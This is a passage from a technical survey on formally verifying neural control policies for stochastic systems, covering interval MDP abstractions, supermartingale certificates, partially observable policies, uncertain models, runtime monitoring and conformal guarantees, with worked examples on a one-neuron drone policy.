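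Another way to save memory is to store a separate distribution for each state variable. With four variables, each divided into 20 parts, a part of the full state space can have 160,000 successors, but four separate distributions need only 80 entries. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 23 times less memory use and guaranteed success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than with an ordinary interval MDP. The largest system tested was a robot with four state variables. The method leaves the number of parts unchanged. It also requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others, so a gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time would probably violate the assumption.

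Solvers have become faster too. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) solves interval MDPs 2 to 4 times faster on average than earlier tools on ordinary processors, and it can be orders of magnitude faster on graphics cards for large models. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) builds the models in parallel and handles properties without a time limit. One of its case studies has 14 state variables, but that number means little without knowing how finely each variable is divided, since even three parts per variable would give 4.8 million parts in total.

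### Comparison with supermartingales

The two approaches are closely related, though they differ in several ways in practice. If a model checker solves a finite model without a time limit, and V(x) is the resulting upper bound on the failure probability for the part that contains x, then V is nonnegative, equals 1 in the unsafe set, and cannot rise on average, even under the adversary's worst choice. V therefore satisfies the nonnegative safety rule, so the model checker has produced a certificate that is constant on each part.

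Finite models are well suited to deadlines. A basic supermartingale bounds the risk over all time, which is a stronger result but doesn't help with a drone that has a fixed risk per flight, because that risk accumulates over flights. A model checker can directly compute the probability that such a drone fails within a deadline, such as 1,000 steps. Without a deadline, the adversary can exploit any slack in the intervals forever. Model checkers can also handle temporal-logic requirements. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reduces these to games on the finite model, though it notes that Lipschitz bounds can enlarge the regions enough to add transitions that never appear in the data.

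A finite model built with the four-step construction above also gives a lower bound on the failure probability, though Bacci and Parker guarantee only the upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the permitted risk, the policy is unacceptable, whereas a failed search for a supermartingale doesn't show whether the policy is acceptable. Gracia and Lahijanian describe barrier certificates as more conservative than abstractions, and the one-neuron example is consistent with this. But Badings and colleagues used trained certificates to prove failure bounds of one in a million, far smaller than the gaps in the tables above. The tasks were different, so it's hard to say which approach gives tighter bounds in general.

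Both approaches need exponentially more cells as the number of state variables grows, but finite models probably become impractical sooner. A verifier can check a certificate one cell at a time and discard each cell afterwards, whereas a model checker needs the transitions between all of them. Splitting a cell also changes the transitions into it from other cells. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) use a similar partition in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* and acknowledge that their method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) raises the same scaling objection to discrete abstractions, and adds that it is usually unrealistic to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. This second criticism applies less to interval models because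 they account for the discretisation error, but they still depend on correct dynamics.

A third party who wants to recheck a result must confirm both the intervals and the solution, and the solution is easier to confirm. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note that model checkers can contain programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faulty external solvers. They extended Storm to output a certificate that gives a number for each state and can be checked with one Bellman step per state. For some lower bounds, the certificate also includes a ranking function, much as lower bounds by induction needed a termination proof. Their checker has been verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, but it covers ordinary MDPs and would need extending to intervals. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective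 ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) provides certificates for combinations of temporal-logic requirements.

To recheck the intervals, the third party has to bound the policy network over every part again. This is about as much work as checking a neural supermartingale on the same number of cells, though there is no second network to bound. Either check requires the policy's weights and the dynamics as well as the file of results.

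An outside certifier who receives a fixed policy with two or three state variables should probably try a finite model first, especially if the requirement has a deadline or the policy may be unsafe. Set-valued models look like the better default when the dynamics are nonlinear. A supermartingale is better when the permitted risk is tiny and there is no time limit, or when the developer can retrain the policy to make the proof succeed. With four or five variables, both approaches require a lot of computation, and the choice may depend mostly on whether the system splits into nearly independent pieces.

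## Policies that see only part of the state

Every method so far assumes that the policy reads the true state. A real drone reads an altimeter or a camera, whose output depends on the state but may not determine it. This is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a set of observations and a sensor model O(z | s), the probability of observing z in state s.

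When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose the sensor in the running example reads x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability. A reading of 10 could mean the drone is at 9 or 11. But if the drone was at 10 one step ago and took action 1, it must now be at 11 or 7, and the reading rules out 7. In this example, a policy that remembers its last position and action can work out the state exactly at every step.

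Usually some doubt remains. A belief is the probability distribution over states given all past actions and observations. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into

b'(s') = O(z | s') · Σₛ P(s' | s, a) · b(s) / C,

where C is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, but even a POMDP with two states has infinitely many beliefs. Many policies therefore use a simpler memory. A finite-state controller has a memory with finitely many values, called nodes. A recurrent neural network stores a list of real numbers and updates it after each observation.

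### Finding a policy and checking one

No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy stays safe with more than a given probability over an unlimited horizon. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) cites Madani and colleagues (1999) for the undecidability of optimal planning. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites the same work for the simpler case of an agent that observes nothing. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) reports that such threshold problems remain undecidable even when only finite-state controllers are allowed, if the number of nodes has no limit.

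In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove that if any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold, then some finite-state controller does too. A program that tries larger and larger controllers will eventually find one, but it may run forever if none exists.

All these results are about the set of all possible policies, whereas a certifier has a single policy to check. With memory m and an update rule u, the closed loop is still an ordinary probabilistic program:

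```
while s is not in the target:
    z := a random reading of s
    m := u(m, z)           # update the memory
    a := π(m)
    w := a random draw     # noise
    s := f(s, a, w)
```

The pair (s, m) is a Markov chain, so every proof rule in the earlier sections applies to it. If the environment has n states and the controller has k nodes, there are at most n·k joint states, and a model checker can compute the failure probability in polynomial time. The certificate V(s, m) may depend on s even though the policy can't see it, because V is part of the proof and nobody has to evaluate it during the flight. If the sensor has a hidden condition, such as a fault, the certifier also adds that to the joint state.

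Undecidability is therefore mainly a problem for the developer, and even for the developer some individual POMDPs are easy. In a variant of Volk and colleagues' board game, someone secretly steals fruit before play begins. The model checker Storm computes a best winning probability of 0.6599, compared with 0.6657 for players who can see what is missing. But Chakraborty and colleagues report that on 5×5 grids where a robot cannot tell the safe cells apart, Storm explored almost 18 million beliefs without finding a policy whose guaranteed probability of staying safe was above 0.

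### A noisy sensor and a broken one

The original one-neuron policy, which has no memory, can also act directly on readings of x + 1 or x − 1. Just above x = 1, it takes action 1 after one reading and almost 0 after the other, so the average action is ½. For larger x the average is higher, so the ranking certificate V(x) = x + 2 still falls by at least 0.5 per step. V is never negative, because no step from outside the target lands below −2. From x = 10, the expected time to reach the target is therefore at most 12/0.5 = 24 steps. With an exact sensor, the certificate x + 1.5 gave a bound of 23 steps.

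The noise does more damage to the supporting invariant. At x = 2, a reading of 1 leads to action ½ and then to 3.5 or −0.5, so runs from 10 no longer stay on the integers. The certificates that relied on the integers, which gave the best bounds on risk, no longer apply. On the real line we can still use the function that is 0 in the target, 1 in the unsafe set and exp(c(x − 20)) in between:

| Reading | Largest c | Bound on failure from x = 10 |
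|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| x + 1 or x − 1 at even odds | 0.445 | 0.012 |
| anywhere between x − 1 and x + 1, chosen by an opponent | 0.346 | 0.031 |

A broken sensor is much worse. If it sticks at 0, the policy always takes action 0, and the state moves up or down by 2 with equal probability. This symmetric random walk, starting from x = 10, reaches 20 before 0 with probability ½.

A certifier can include such a fault as a hidden state. Suppose the sensor is exact at first, and after each step it sticks at 0 for good with probability p. On the integers from −1 upwards, the joint certificate

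- V(x, working) = 1.839^(x − 20) + p(x + 1)(x + 4)/42
- V(x, stuck) = (x + 1)/21

satisfies the nonnegative safety rule. While the sensor works, the first term never rises on average. The second falls by px/21, which exactly pays for the chance of switching to the stuck formula. From x = 10 the failure probability is at most 0.00226 + 3.67p, or 0.0059 for p = 0.001. A fault that occurs about once in a thousand steps thus makes the bound 2.6 times as large.

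This calculation also suggests a repair, which is to have the policy take action 1 whenever the sensor reads 0. While the loop runs, the true x is above 1, so an exact sensor reads 0 only when it has failed. With this change, the drone behaves as it did with a working sensor.

### Controllers extracted from recurrent networks

For a recurrent policy, the joint state includes the network's memory, which may hold dozens of numbers, far too many to divide into cells. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the network and checking that instead.

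In their 2019 paper, Carr and colleagues designed the controller's memory by hand for each task. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu extracted it automatically. They inserted a small network that compresses the RNN's memory into B numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most 3ᴮ memory nodes. They then used simulated runs to find which node follows which after each action and observation. The model checker PRISM combines the controller with the POMDP and computes the result.

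If the controller fails, the next step is to examine its choices in the critical states. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training data, and more decisive ones suggest that the controller needs more memory. In the smallest example, three states look identical to the agent. A controller with one node that always moves up reaches the goal with probability ⅓, while one with two nodes that alternates between up and down meets the required probability of 0.9.

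The largest task was a grid with moving obstacles and 160,000 states. Training, extracting and checking a nine-node controller for it took 8,173 seconds, and the controller reached the target safely with probability 0.98. PRISM's own POMDP solver ran out of memory at 625 states. On some tasks, the paper's table shows gaps of more than 2% from optimal, although the paper describes its results as within 2%. On one maze, the extracted controller's expected cost was 13.29, while an established solver achieved 12.04.

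*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains the recurrent network with PPO and then extracts a controller whose size the user can set. Training took about 23 minutes per task and extraction 2 to 8 minutes. The table compares the network, the extracted controller with three nodes, and a controller from SAYNT, an existing solver that does not use neural networks. The first two rows are expected rewards and the others are success probabilities, so higher is better in every row.

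| Task | States | Network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) | SAYNT (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In both papers, the proof covers the extracted controller, and the network is tested only in simulation. Hudák and colleagues ran about 512 simulations per policy. If none of 512 runs fails, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability still extends to 0.7%.

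As with distilled policies, transferring the proof to the network would require a proven limit on how much the network differs from the verified policy. Even if the two chose different actions with probability at most 0.001 after every possible history, their probabilities of failing within 100 steps could differ by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Deploying the controller makes more sense. In the table it loses little compared with the network, and a controller with three nodes takes little compute to run. But these are finite models with at most 158,000 different observations, so the results provide little evidence about policies that read real-valued sensors or images.

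### Building the controller with a model checker

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, CPLUS, needs no neural network. It starts from a planner that chooses actions by sampling possible futures, and proceeds in rounds:

1. ask the planner which action it would take after selected histories;
2. build a finite-state controller that fits the answers;
3. have Storm compute the controller's failure probability;
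4. if that is too high, take the failed runs that Storm returns, find a point where the controller departs from the planner, and add that history to the list.

If the failed runs contain no such point, the method stops without a solution. Errors in the planner don't invalidate the proof, because Storm checks the finished controller.

CPLUS can find controllers with many more nodes than Hudák and colleagues use, but only on small models. One task requires a robot to move right 50 times and then down. CPLUS solved it in 139 seconds with 53 nodes, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers by size, found nothing in ten minutes. On a card game with 197 states, CPLUS took 225 seconds and used 356 nodes, and it timed out on the next larger version, which has 356 states. On random 20×20 grids, CPLUS failed to reach a safety probability of 0.5 in all five cases. PAYNT succeeded in four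 of them within about 0.01 seconds, using single-node controllers.

A controller may also have to work in several possible environments. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies finite sets of POMDPs with the same actions and observations, one of which is the real environment. The environment's identity is one more hidden variable in the joint state. It never changes, and the certifier takes the worst result over its values. In one example, an obstacle can be in any of three places. A two-node controller determines which place it is and hits the obstacle with probability at most about 2%.

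Galesloot and colleagues can evaluate a controller on more than 100,000 environments by exploiting what the environments have in common. Hudák and colleagues apply their own extraction method to such sets. For a drone task with 3,200 environments of up to 44,000 states each, they proved a worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for Galesloot and colleagues' method. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Hudák and colleagues could run the older method on this task only by limiting it to one node. The older method did better on a set of 12,000 much smaller environments.

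### Cameras

Nobody can write down the sensor model O(z | s) for a camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter. Certifiers work around this in two main ways.

The first is to train a network to simulate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A generative adversarial network generates a plausible image from the aircraft's state. Joining this generator to the controller gives a single network with few inputs that maps state to action, so existing verification tools can handle the closed loop.

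The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so the paper includes a recall metric that estimates what share of plausible images the generator covers. This estimate depends on the images available for comparison. If nobody photographed the runway in snow, neither the generator nor the metric is likely to reveal that snowy images are missing.

The generator may have random inputs that represent conditions such as lighting. A model that redraws these inputs at every step lets their effects average out, as the errors of the x ± 1 sensor do, but real lighting can stay the same for a whole run. Treating the inputs as if an opponent chose them avoids this problem but gives looser bounds.

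The second way is to assume a limit on the perception error and prove that the policy works for any reading within that limit. The last row of the sensor table shows this case for an error of at most 1. V(x) = x + 2 no longer proves that the policy reaches the target, because just above x = 1 the opponent can hold the action close to 0. But the function that equals x + 3 outside the target and 0 inside it still falls by at least 1 per step on average, so the expected time to reach the target from x = 10 is at most 13 steps.

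Like the earlier proofs, which cover any action within stated limits, this proof covers every perception network that stays within the limit. The difficulty is justifying the limit. If the network exceeds it with probability at most q at each step, whatever has happened so far, then counting every run in which this happens as a failure adds at most 13q to the bound. For q = 0.001, the bound becomes 0.031 + 0.013 = 0.044.

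The certifier needs q to hold for every state and scene separately, which is far harder to test than an average error rate over test images. The average does not establish q, because a perception network that is wrong on 0.1% of test images may be wrong every time the aircraft passes one junction. If the aircraft always passes that junction, every run exceeds the limit.

### Certificates over beliefs

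A guard that overrides dangerous actions cannot use V(s, m), because it can't observe s directly. It needs a certificate it can compute from the observations, and the belief is the natural input.

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) treats Bayes' rule as a dynamical system whose state is the belief, and uses sums of squares to search for barrier certificates over beliefs. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) used similar certificates for POMDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues require that at every moment, and for every sequence of observations, the belief assigns the unsafe states a total probability of at most λ. This limits the risk at each moment but not over a whole run.

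Roboticists have built guards of this kind. In *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023), Vahs, Pek and Tumova corrected a quadrotor's actions up to 1,000 times per second using beliefs from an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026), Han, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to an unknown number of moving objects and tested it underwater.

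*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) is the work closest to a supermartingale certificate. It represents the belief by thousands of sample states, called particles, which together contain more than 10,000 numbers. One of the test robots starts at an unknown position and can locate itself only by bumping into walls. To ensure that the robot gathers enough information, the paper uses a function W of the belief that is positive while the particles are too spread out. At each measurement, the controller must choose an action for which the expected next value of W is at most c·W, for some c below 1. W is therefore a supermartingale until the robot has located itself.

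Vahs and colleagues learn W by reinforcement learning and prove conditions under which a value function has this property. In 10,000 dimensions, nobody can check a learned W cell by cell, so the guarantee depends on how well training worked. A separate guard limits the probability of entering unsafe states over a finite period, an improvement on earlier limits that applied only to single moments. Its guarantee is statistical and assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which Vahs and colleagues acknowledge is not the case when there are few particles.

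There seems to be no published supermartingale certificate for a trained recurrent policy, either on the joint state or over beliefs. For small systems, though, a certifier can get a belief certificate from a joint one by averaging:

V̄(b, m) = Σₛ b(s) · V(s, m).

If V meets the nonnegative safety rule and the run freezes when it enters the unsafe set, V̄ is also a supermartingale. It bounds the probability of failure given everything the agent has observed.

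For the sensor that may stick at 0, with p = 0.001, the bound is 0.0059 while the sensor reads 10. If the next reading is 0, the sensor must have failed, and the drone is at 11 or 7 with equal probability. The bound then rises to ½(12/21 + 8/21), about 0.48, so a monitor that computes V̄ can raise an alarm immediately. However, the calculation needs the exact belief, and a particle filter only approximates it.

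## When the environment is not fully known

Every certificate so far is a proof about a model. The bounds for the one-neuron policy assume that the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability. If the true probability of +2 is 0.6, the failure probability from x = 10 is about 0.024, eleven times the probability under the model. The certificate 1.839^(x − 20) then rises by 17% on average at each step, so it no longer gives a valid bound on the failure probability.

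If a certifier doubts the model of the environment, they can estimate it from data, certify the policy for a range of models at once, or monitor whether the certificate still holds after deployment.

### Learning the model from samples

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that observing transitions, however many, is not enough to certify that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1 when the transition probabilities are unknown. This holds even when the environment has finitely many states.

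Akshay and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn a correct ranking supermartingale (RSM), or check a proposed one, with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the system and the required confidence. Their proof uses a system with a start, a waiting state and a target. From the waiting state, a run moves to the target with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays. For any ε above 0, the run reaches the target with probability 1. But until a sampled run leaves the waiting state, the data look the same as data from a system with no exit. Seeing the exit with probability 1 − δ takes about ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) samples, which is about 3 million for δ = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Because this number grows without limit as ε shrinks, and ε is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough for every ε.

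In this small system someone could guess V correctly, since the values 2, 1 and 0 form an RSM for every ε > 0, but nobody could confirm the guess. If there are two connected waiting states and only one has the exit, V must be lower at that state, so no single guess is right for both possible locations of the exit.

For safety, an unseen bad transition matters more than an unseen good one. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a gust wedging the drone in a tree, a record of a million steps has a 37% chance of containing no such gust. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that certifiers can rule out unseen bad transitions only if they know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition.

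With a known p_min, Akshay and colleagues obtain a certificate in three steps:

1. estimate the transition probabilities from samples;
2. compute V(s), the expected time to the target in the estimated model, by solving linear equations;
3. show that V is still an RSM in the real system.

In the estimated model, V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the total error in the estimated probabilities, summed over all states, actions and successors. The expected next value in the real system differs from the estimate by at most Bη, so V still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. This bound is positive if η < 1/B, in which case the certificate also holds for the real system.

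The lower bound p_min limits B in advance. If every state has a path to the target of at most D steps, a run completes such a path with probability at least p_minᴰ, so the expected time is at most D/p_minᴰ. The estimated probabilities may be somewhat too low, so the proof uses p_min/2 for the estimated model and requires

η < (p_min/2)ᴰ / D.

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the error must be below 6.25 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes on the order of 10¹⁴ samples, or about eight years at a million per second. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with D, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this is avoidable. D is also unknown, and the only available bound is that it is less than the number of states.

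In practice, a certifier can compute B for the estimated model and use the condition η < 1/B directly. Akshay and colleagues tested how strict this condition is on seven small systems:

| System | Error η | Largest value B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest true fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward moves 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward move 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
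| Cycle, all forward moves 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| System without cycles | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition fails for three systems, but the certificate is valid for all seven. In the first row, V is 150, 200 and 150 at the three states outside the target. These are the values for a walk around a ring of four states that moves to each neighbour with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays put. The condition allows for an error of 200 × 0.0167 = 3.33 in the expected next value of V, which is more than the expected fall of 1. The true expected falls are 1.5, 0.875 and 0.5.

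The condition is so pessimistic partly because the bound for each state includes the errors at all the others. It also doesn't use the fact that the errors at any one state add up to zero, since probabilities add up to 1. If η_s is the error at state s alone, V falls there by at least 1 − Bη_s/2. If the error in the first row is spread evenly over the three states, V falls by at least 0.44 at each of them, which would be enough to certify the system.

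The experiment is weaker evidence about learning than it appears from the table. Akshay and colleagues started with a known model and perturbed it slightly to create the "real" system, rather than estimating these models from samples. A model estimated from too little data could lack a rare transition altogether, which is a different kind of error from a slight perturbation.

### Certifying a range of models

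The certifier often knows the form of the model but not the constants in it, such as a friction coefficient or the probability of an upward gust. In a parametric Markov decision process (MDP), the transition probabilities depend on unknown constants, called parameters, that lie in a known range. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends supermartingale certificates to such models, including ones with continuous states.

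Parameter flattening adds the parameters u to the state and keeps them constant during the run. The result is an ordinary MDP with states (s, u), so the usual proof rules apply. The previous section added the unknown identity of a POMDP to the state in the same way. A parametric supermartingale is then a function V(s, u) that meets the conditions of the chosen rule for every u in the range.

In the one-neuron example, let q be the unknown probability of +2. On the integers, x changes by 4q − 3 on average at each step, so

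V(x, q) = (x + 1)/(3 − 4q)

falls by exactly 1 for every q below ¾. The expected time from x = 10 is at most 11 steps for q = 0.5, 18.3 for q = 0.6 and 55 for q = 0.7.

For risk, V(x) = 1.446^(x − 20) satisfies the nonnegative safety rule for every q up to 0.6 and bounds the failure probability by 0.025. Because this certificate doesn't depend on q, it remains valid if q changes from step to step, as wind usually does. A certificate that depends on q assumes that q stays fixed during the run.

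Data can narrow the range. Suppose someone records 1,000 independent gusts and half of them are upward. By Hoeffding's inequality, q is below 0.55 with 99% confidence, and V(x) = 1.628^(x − 20) then proves that the probability of failure is at most 0.0077. The impossibility result does not apply because the certifier has assumed that every gust is +2 or −2. The 99% confidence holds only if that assumption is correct.

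Mallik and Žikelić's tool uses an SMT solver to search for polynomial templates. It can look for either a certificate that covers every possible policy or a policy along with its certificate. In the second case, the policy may depend on u, so a certifier should check that the deployed policy doesn't require the values of constants that nobody has measured.

One of their examples is a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and must reach 90. Each step adds an action of at most 0.6, an unknown constant u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, and noise between −0.75 and 0.25. The tool found the constant action 0.6 and the certificate

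V(s, u₁) = 0.5u₁ − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s.

The certificate is valid but very weak. The walk moves forward by at least 0.1 per step even under the worst noise, so it always arrives within 880 steps. But V falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, which for u₁ = 0.25 gives a bound of about six trillion steps on the expected time.

The tool can also divide a range of parameters into a region where some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9, a region where no policy does better than 0.9, and an undecided remainder. It splits undecided boxes until the remainder is small enough. With both u₁ and the noise scale unknown, it decided 87.5% of the range in 177 seconds using the solver MathSAT5. With Z3, it decided 60% in 214 seconds but did not reach 70% within the 900-second limit. With only the noise scale unknown, it decided 85% in 91 seconds using MathSAT5, and did not reach 87.5% with either solver.

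All these tests use one walk with a single state variable and at most two parameters. The method requires polynomial dynamics and policies, which rules out most trained networks. Parameter flattening doesn't require polynomials and should work with neural certificates, but a cell-by-cell verifier would have to treat each parameter as another state variable. At 200 cells per variable, one unknown parameter would make the check take 200 times as long.

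### Watching the certificate in use

If nobody can state a reliable range of models, the operator can still check whether the certificate holds in the real environment. The certificate's conditions concern averages, so V may rise on any single step of a good run, and the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for doing this.

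The running example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and has to come within 1 unit of it. At each step, it moves 0.01 closer with probability ¾ or slips back by 0.01 with probability ¼. If x is its distance from the target, V(x) = x therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average. The real environment has a hill between x = 7 and x = 3 that raises the probability of slipping, by an amount *a* at the steepest point, x = 5.

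The monitor gives each slip a score of ¾ and each forward step a score of −¼. If the model is correct, the average score is ¼·¾ − ¾·¼ = 0. On the hill it is positive. The monitor then bets on these scores with imaginary money:

- it starts with a wealth of 1;
- before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1;
- after the step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ·score.

With λ = ½, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. As long as the certificate condition holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the nonnegative safety rule, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. An ordinary test at the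 5% level, repeated after every step, would not have this guarantee.

Larger violations trigger an alarm much sooner. If a = ¼, the robot slips half the time at the steepest point. With λ = ½, the wealth there typically grows by about 20% every two steps and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If a = 1/16, reaching 20 takes about 300 steps even with the best stake, ⅓. In that case the robot still gets closer to its target by at least 0.00375 per step on average, so V is still an RSM, but with a smaller ε. An alarm therefore shows that the stated condition has failed, but the property may still hold.

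The best stake is unknown, so the monitor chooses one by predicting the next score from past ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting the past scores: equally, more heavily for recent scores, and more heavily for scores from nearby states. They also split the starting wealth between several versions of a strategy, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. For three control systems, the table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in steps.

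| Change to the system | Steps with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
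| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Weighting by nearby states helps most when the condition fails in only part of the state space. In the building, V falls by more than necessary in most places, so a monitor's average over all states masks the violations.

Giacobbe and colleagues also monitored 16 of the neural policies and certificates from Badings and colleagues, under added disturbances. The monitor that used nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, and the other two in about 11%. It is unclear how many of these alarms were correct, because the researchers had slowed the dynamics to get longer runs and did not verify that the certificates still held for the slower systems, even without disturbances.

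### When the monitor stays silent

A silent monitor is only weak evidence that the certificate holds. With the linear controller's feedback 5% weaker, the condition failed at every step, but fewer than half the runs raised an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that if the average score stays at or above ε, and the monitor bets all its wealth at a suitable fixed stake, then

8/ε² · ln(1/(δγ))

steps are enough to raise an alarm with probability 1 − γ. The average score in this test was 0.00955. For δ = γ = 0.05, the formula gives about 526,000 steps, 16 times the longest run in the experiment.

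The monitor also collects data only from the states that the run visits. If a drone has never flown in a crosswind, the monitor provides no evidence about crosswinds. The monitor must also observe the state, or at least enough of it to compute V, which is a problem for policies that rely on cameras.

An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the one-neuron policy flies repeatedly from x = 10 and q is 0.6 instead of 0.5. For V(x) = x + 1, each step gives a score of +1 or −1. Even with the best stake, the wealth takes about 150 steps, or nine or ten flights, to reach 20. By then, the drone has had about a one-in-five chance of entering the unsafe set. Monitoring works better for slow deterioration over thousands of steps than for a model that was badly wrong from the start, so the operator should probably begin with low-risk flights.

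### Statistical guarantees without a certificate

Conformal prediction does not use a model. If a tester records the highest x in each of 99 flights, the hundredth flight has at most a 1% chance of exceeding them all, because each of the 100 flights is equally likely to be the highest. This bound requires only that the flights be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related method, conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss instead of the probability of exceeding a threshold.

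Like any estimate from test runs, the guarantee covers only the conditions that produced the recorded flights. Retraining the policy changes those conditions because the drone then visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for this change by adding a safety margin based on how much the new policy differs from the old one.

Another approach is to reweight the old data by how much more or less likely each run is under the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) warns that these ratios are hard to estimate when there are many variables, and that errors in them void the guarantee. Its method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits the ratio between the new policy and the safe one. Unlike these methods, a supermartingale certificate covers states that no test run has visited, but it depends on the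 model.

Some recent work combines samples with certificates. The results are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that they hold up to a small error with high confidence over the choice of samples. How far ahead they reach seems to depend on what the certifier already knows:

- If both the dynamics and the noise are unknown, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) guarantees safety for one step.
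- If the dynamics are known and only the distribution of the noise is unknown, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) extends the guarantee to a fixed number of steps.
- Under the same assumption, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) covers runs of unlimited length, which no earlier method of this kind had done.

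Assuming that the dynamics are known and the noise is unknown is realistic for a drone, because its manufacturer understands the mechanics much better than the wind. The assumption is much less realistic for traffic or people, because nobody has a reliable equation for predicting their behavior.

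## Ways a finished certificate can be wrong

A certificate can be wrong even when the model of the environment is right. A reviewer should first check the theorem behind the certificate, because if the theorem is false, the rest of the file cannot support the certificate's claim.

### A false proof rule

Control engineers often describe safety with a function h that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) required the expected rate of change of h, in continuous time, to be at least −h wherever h is positive. Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe, because h can shrink no faster than exponentially and so never reaches 0. The paper claimed to prove that a noisy system also stays safe forever, with probability 1.

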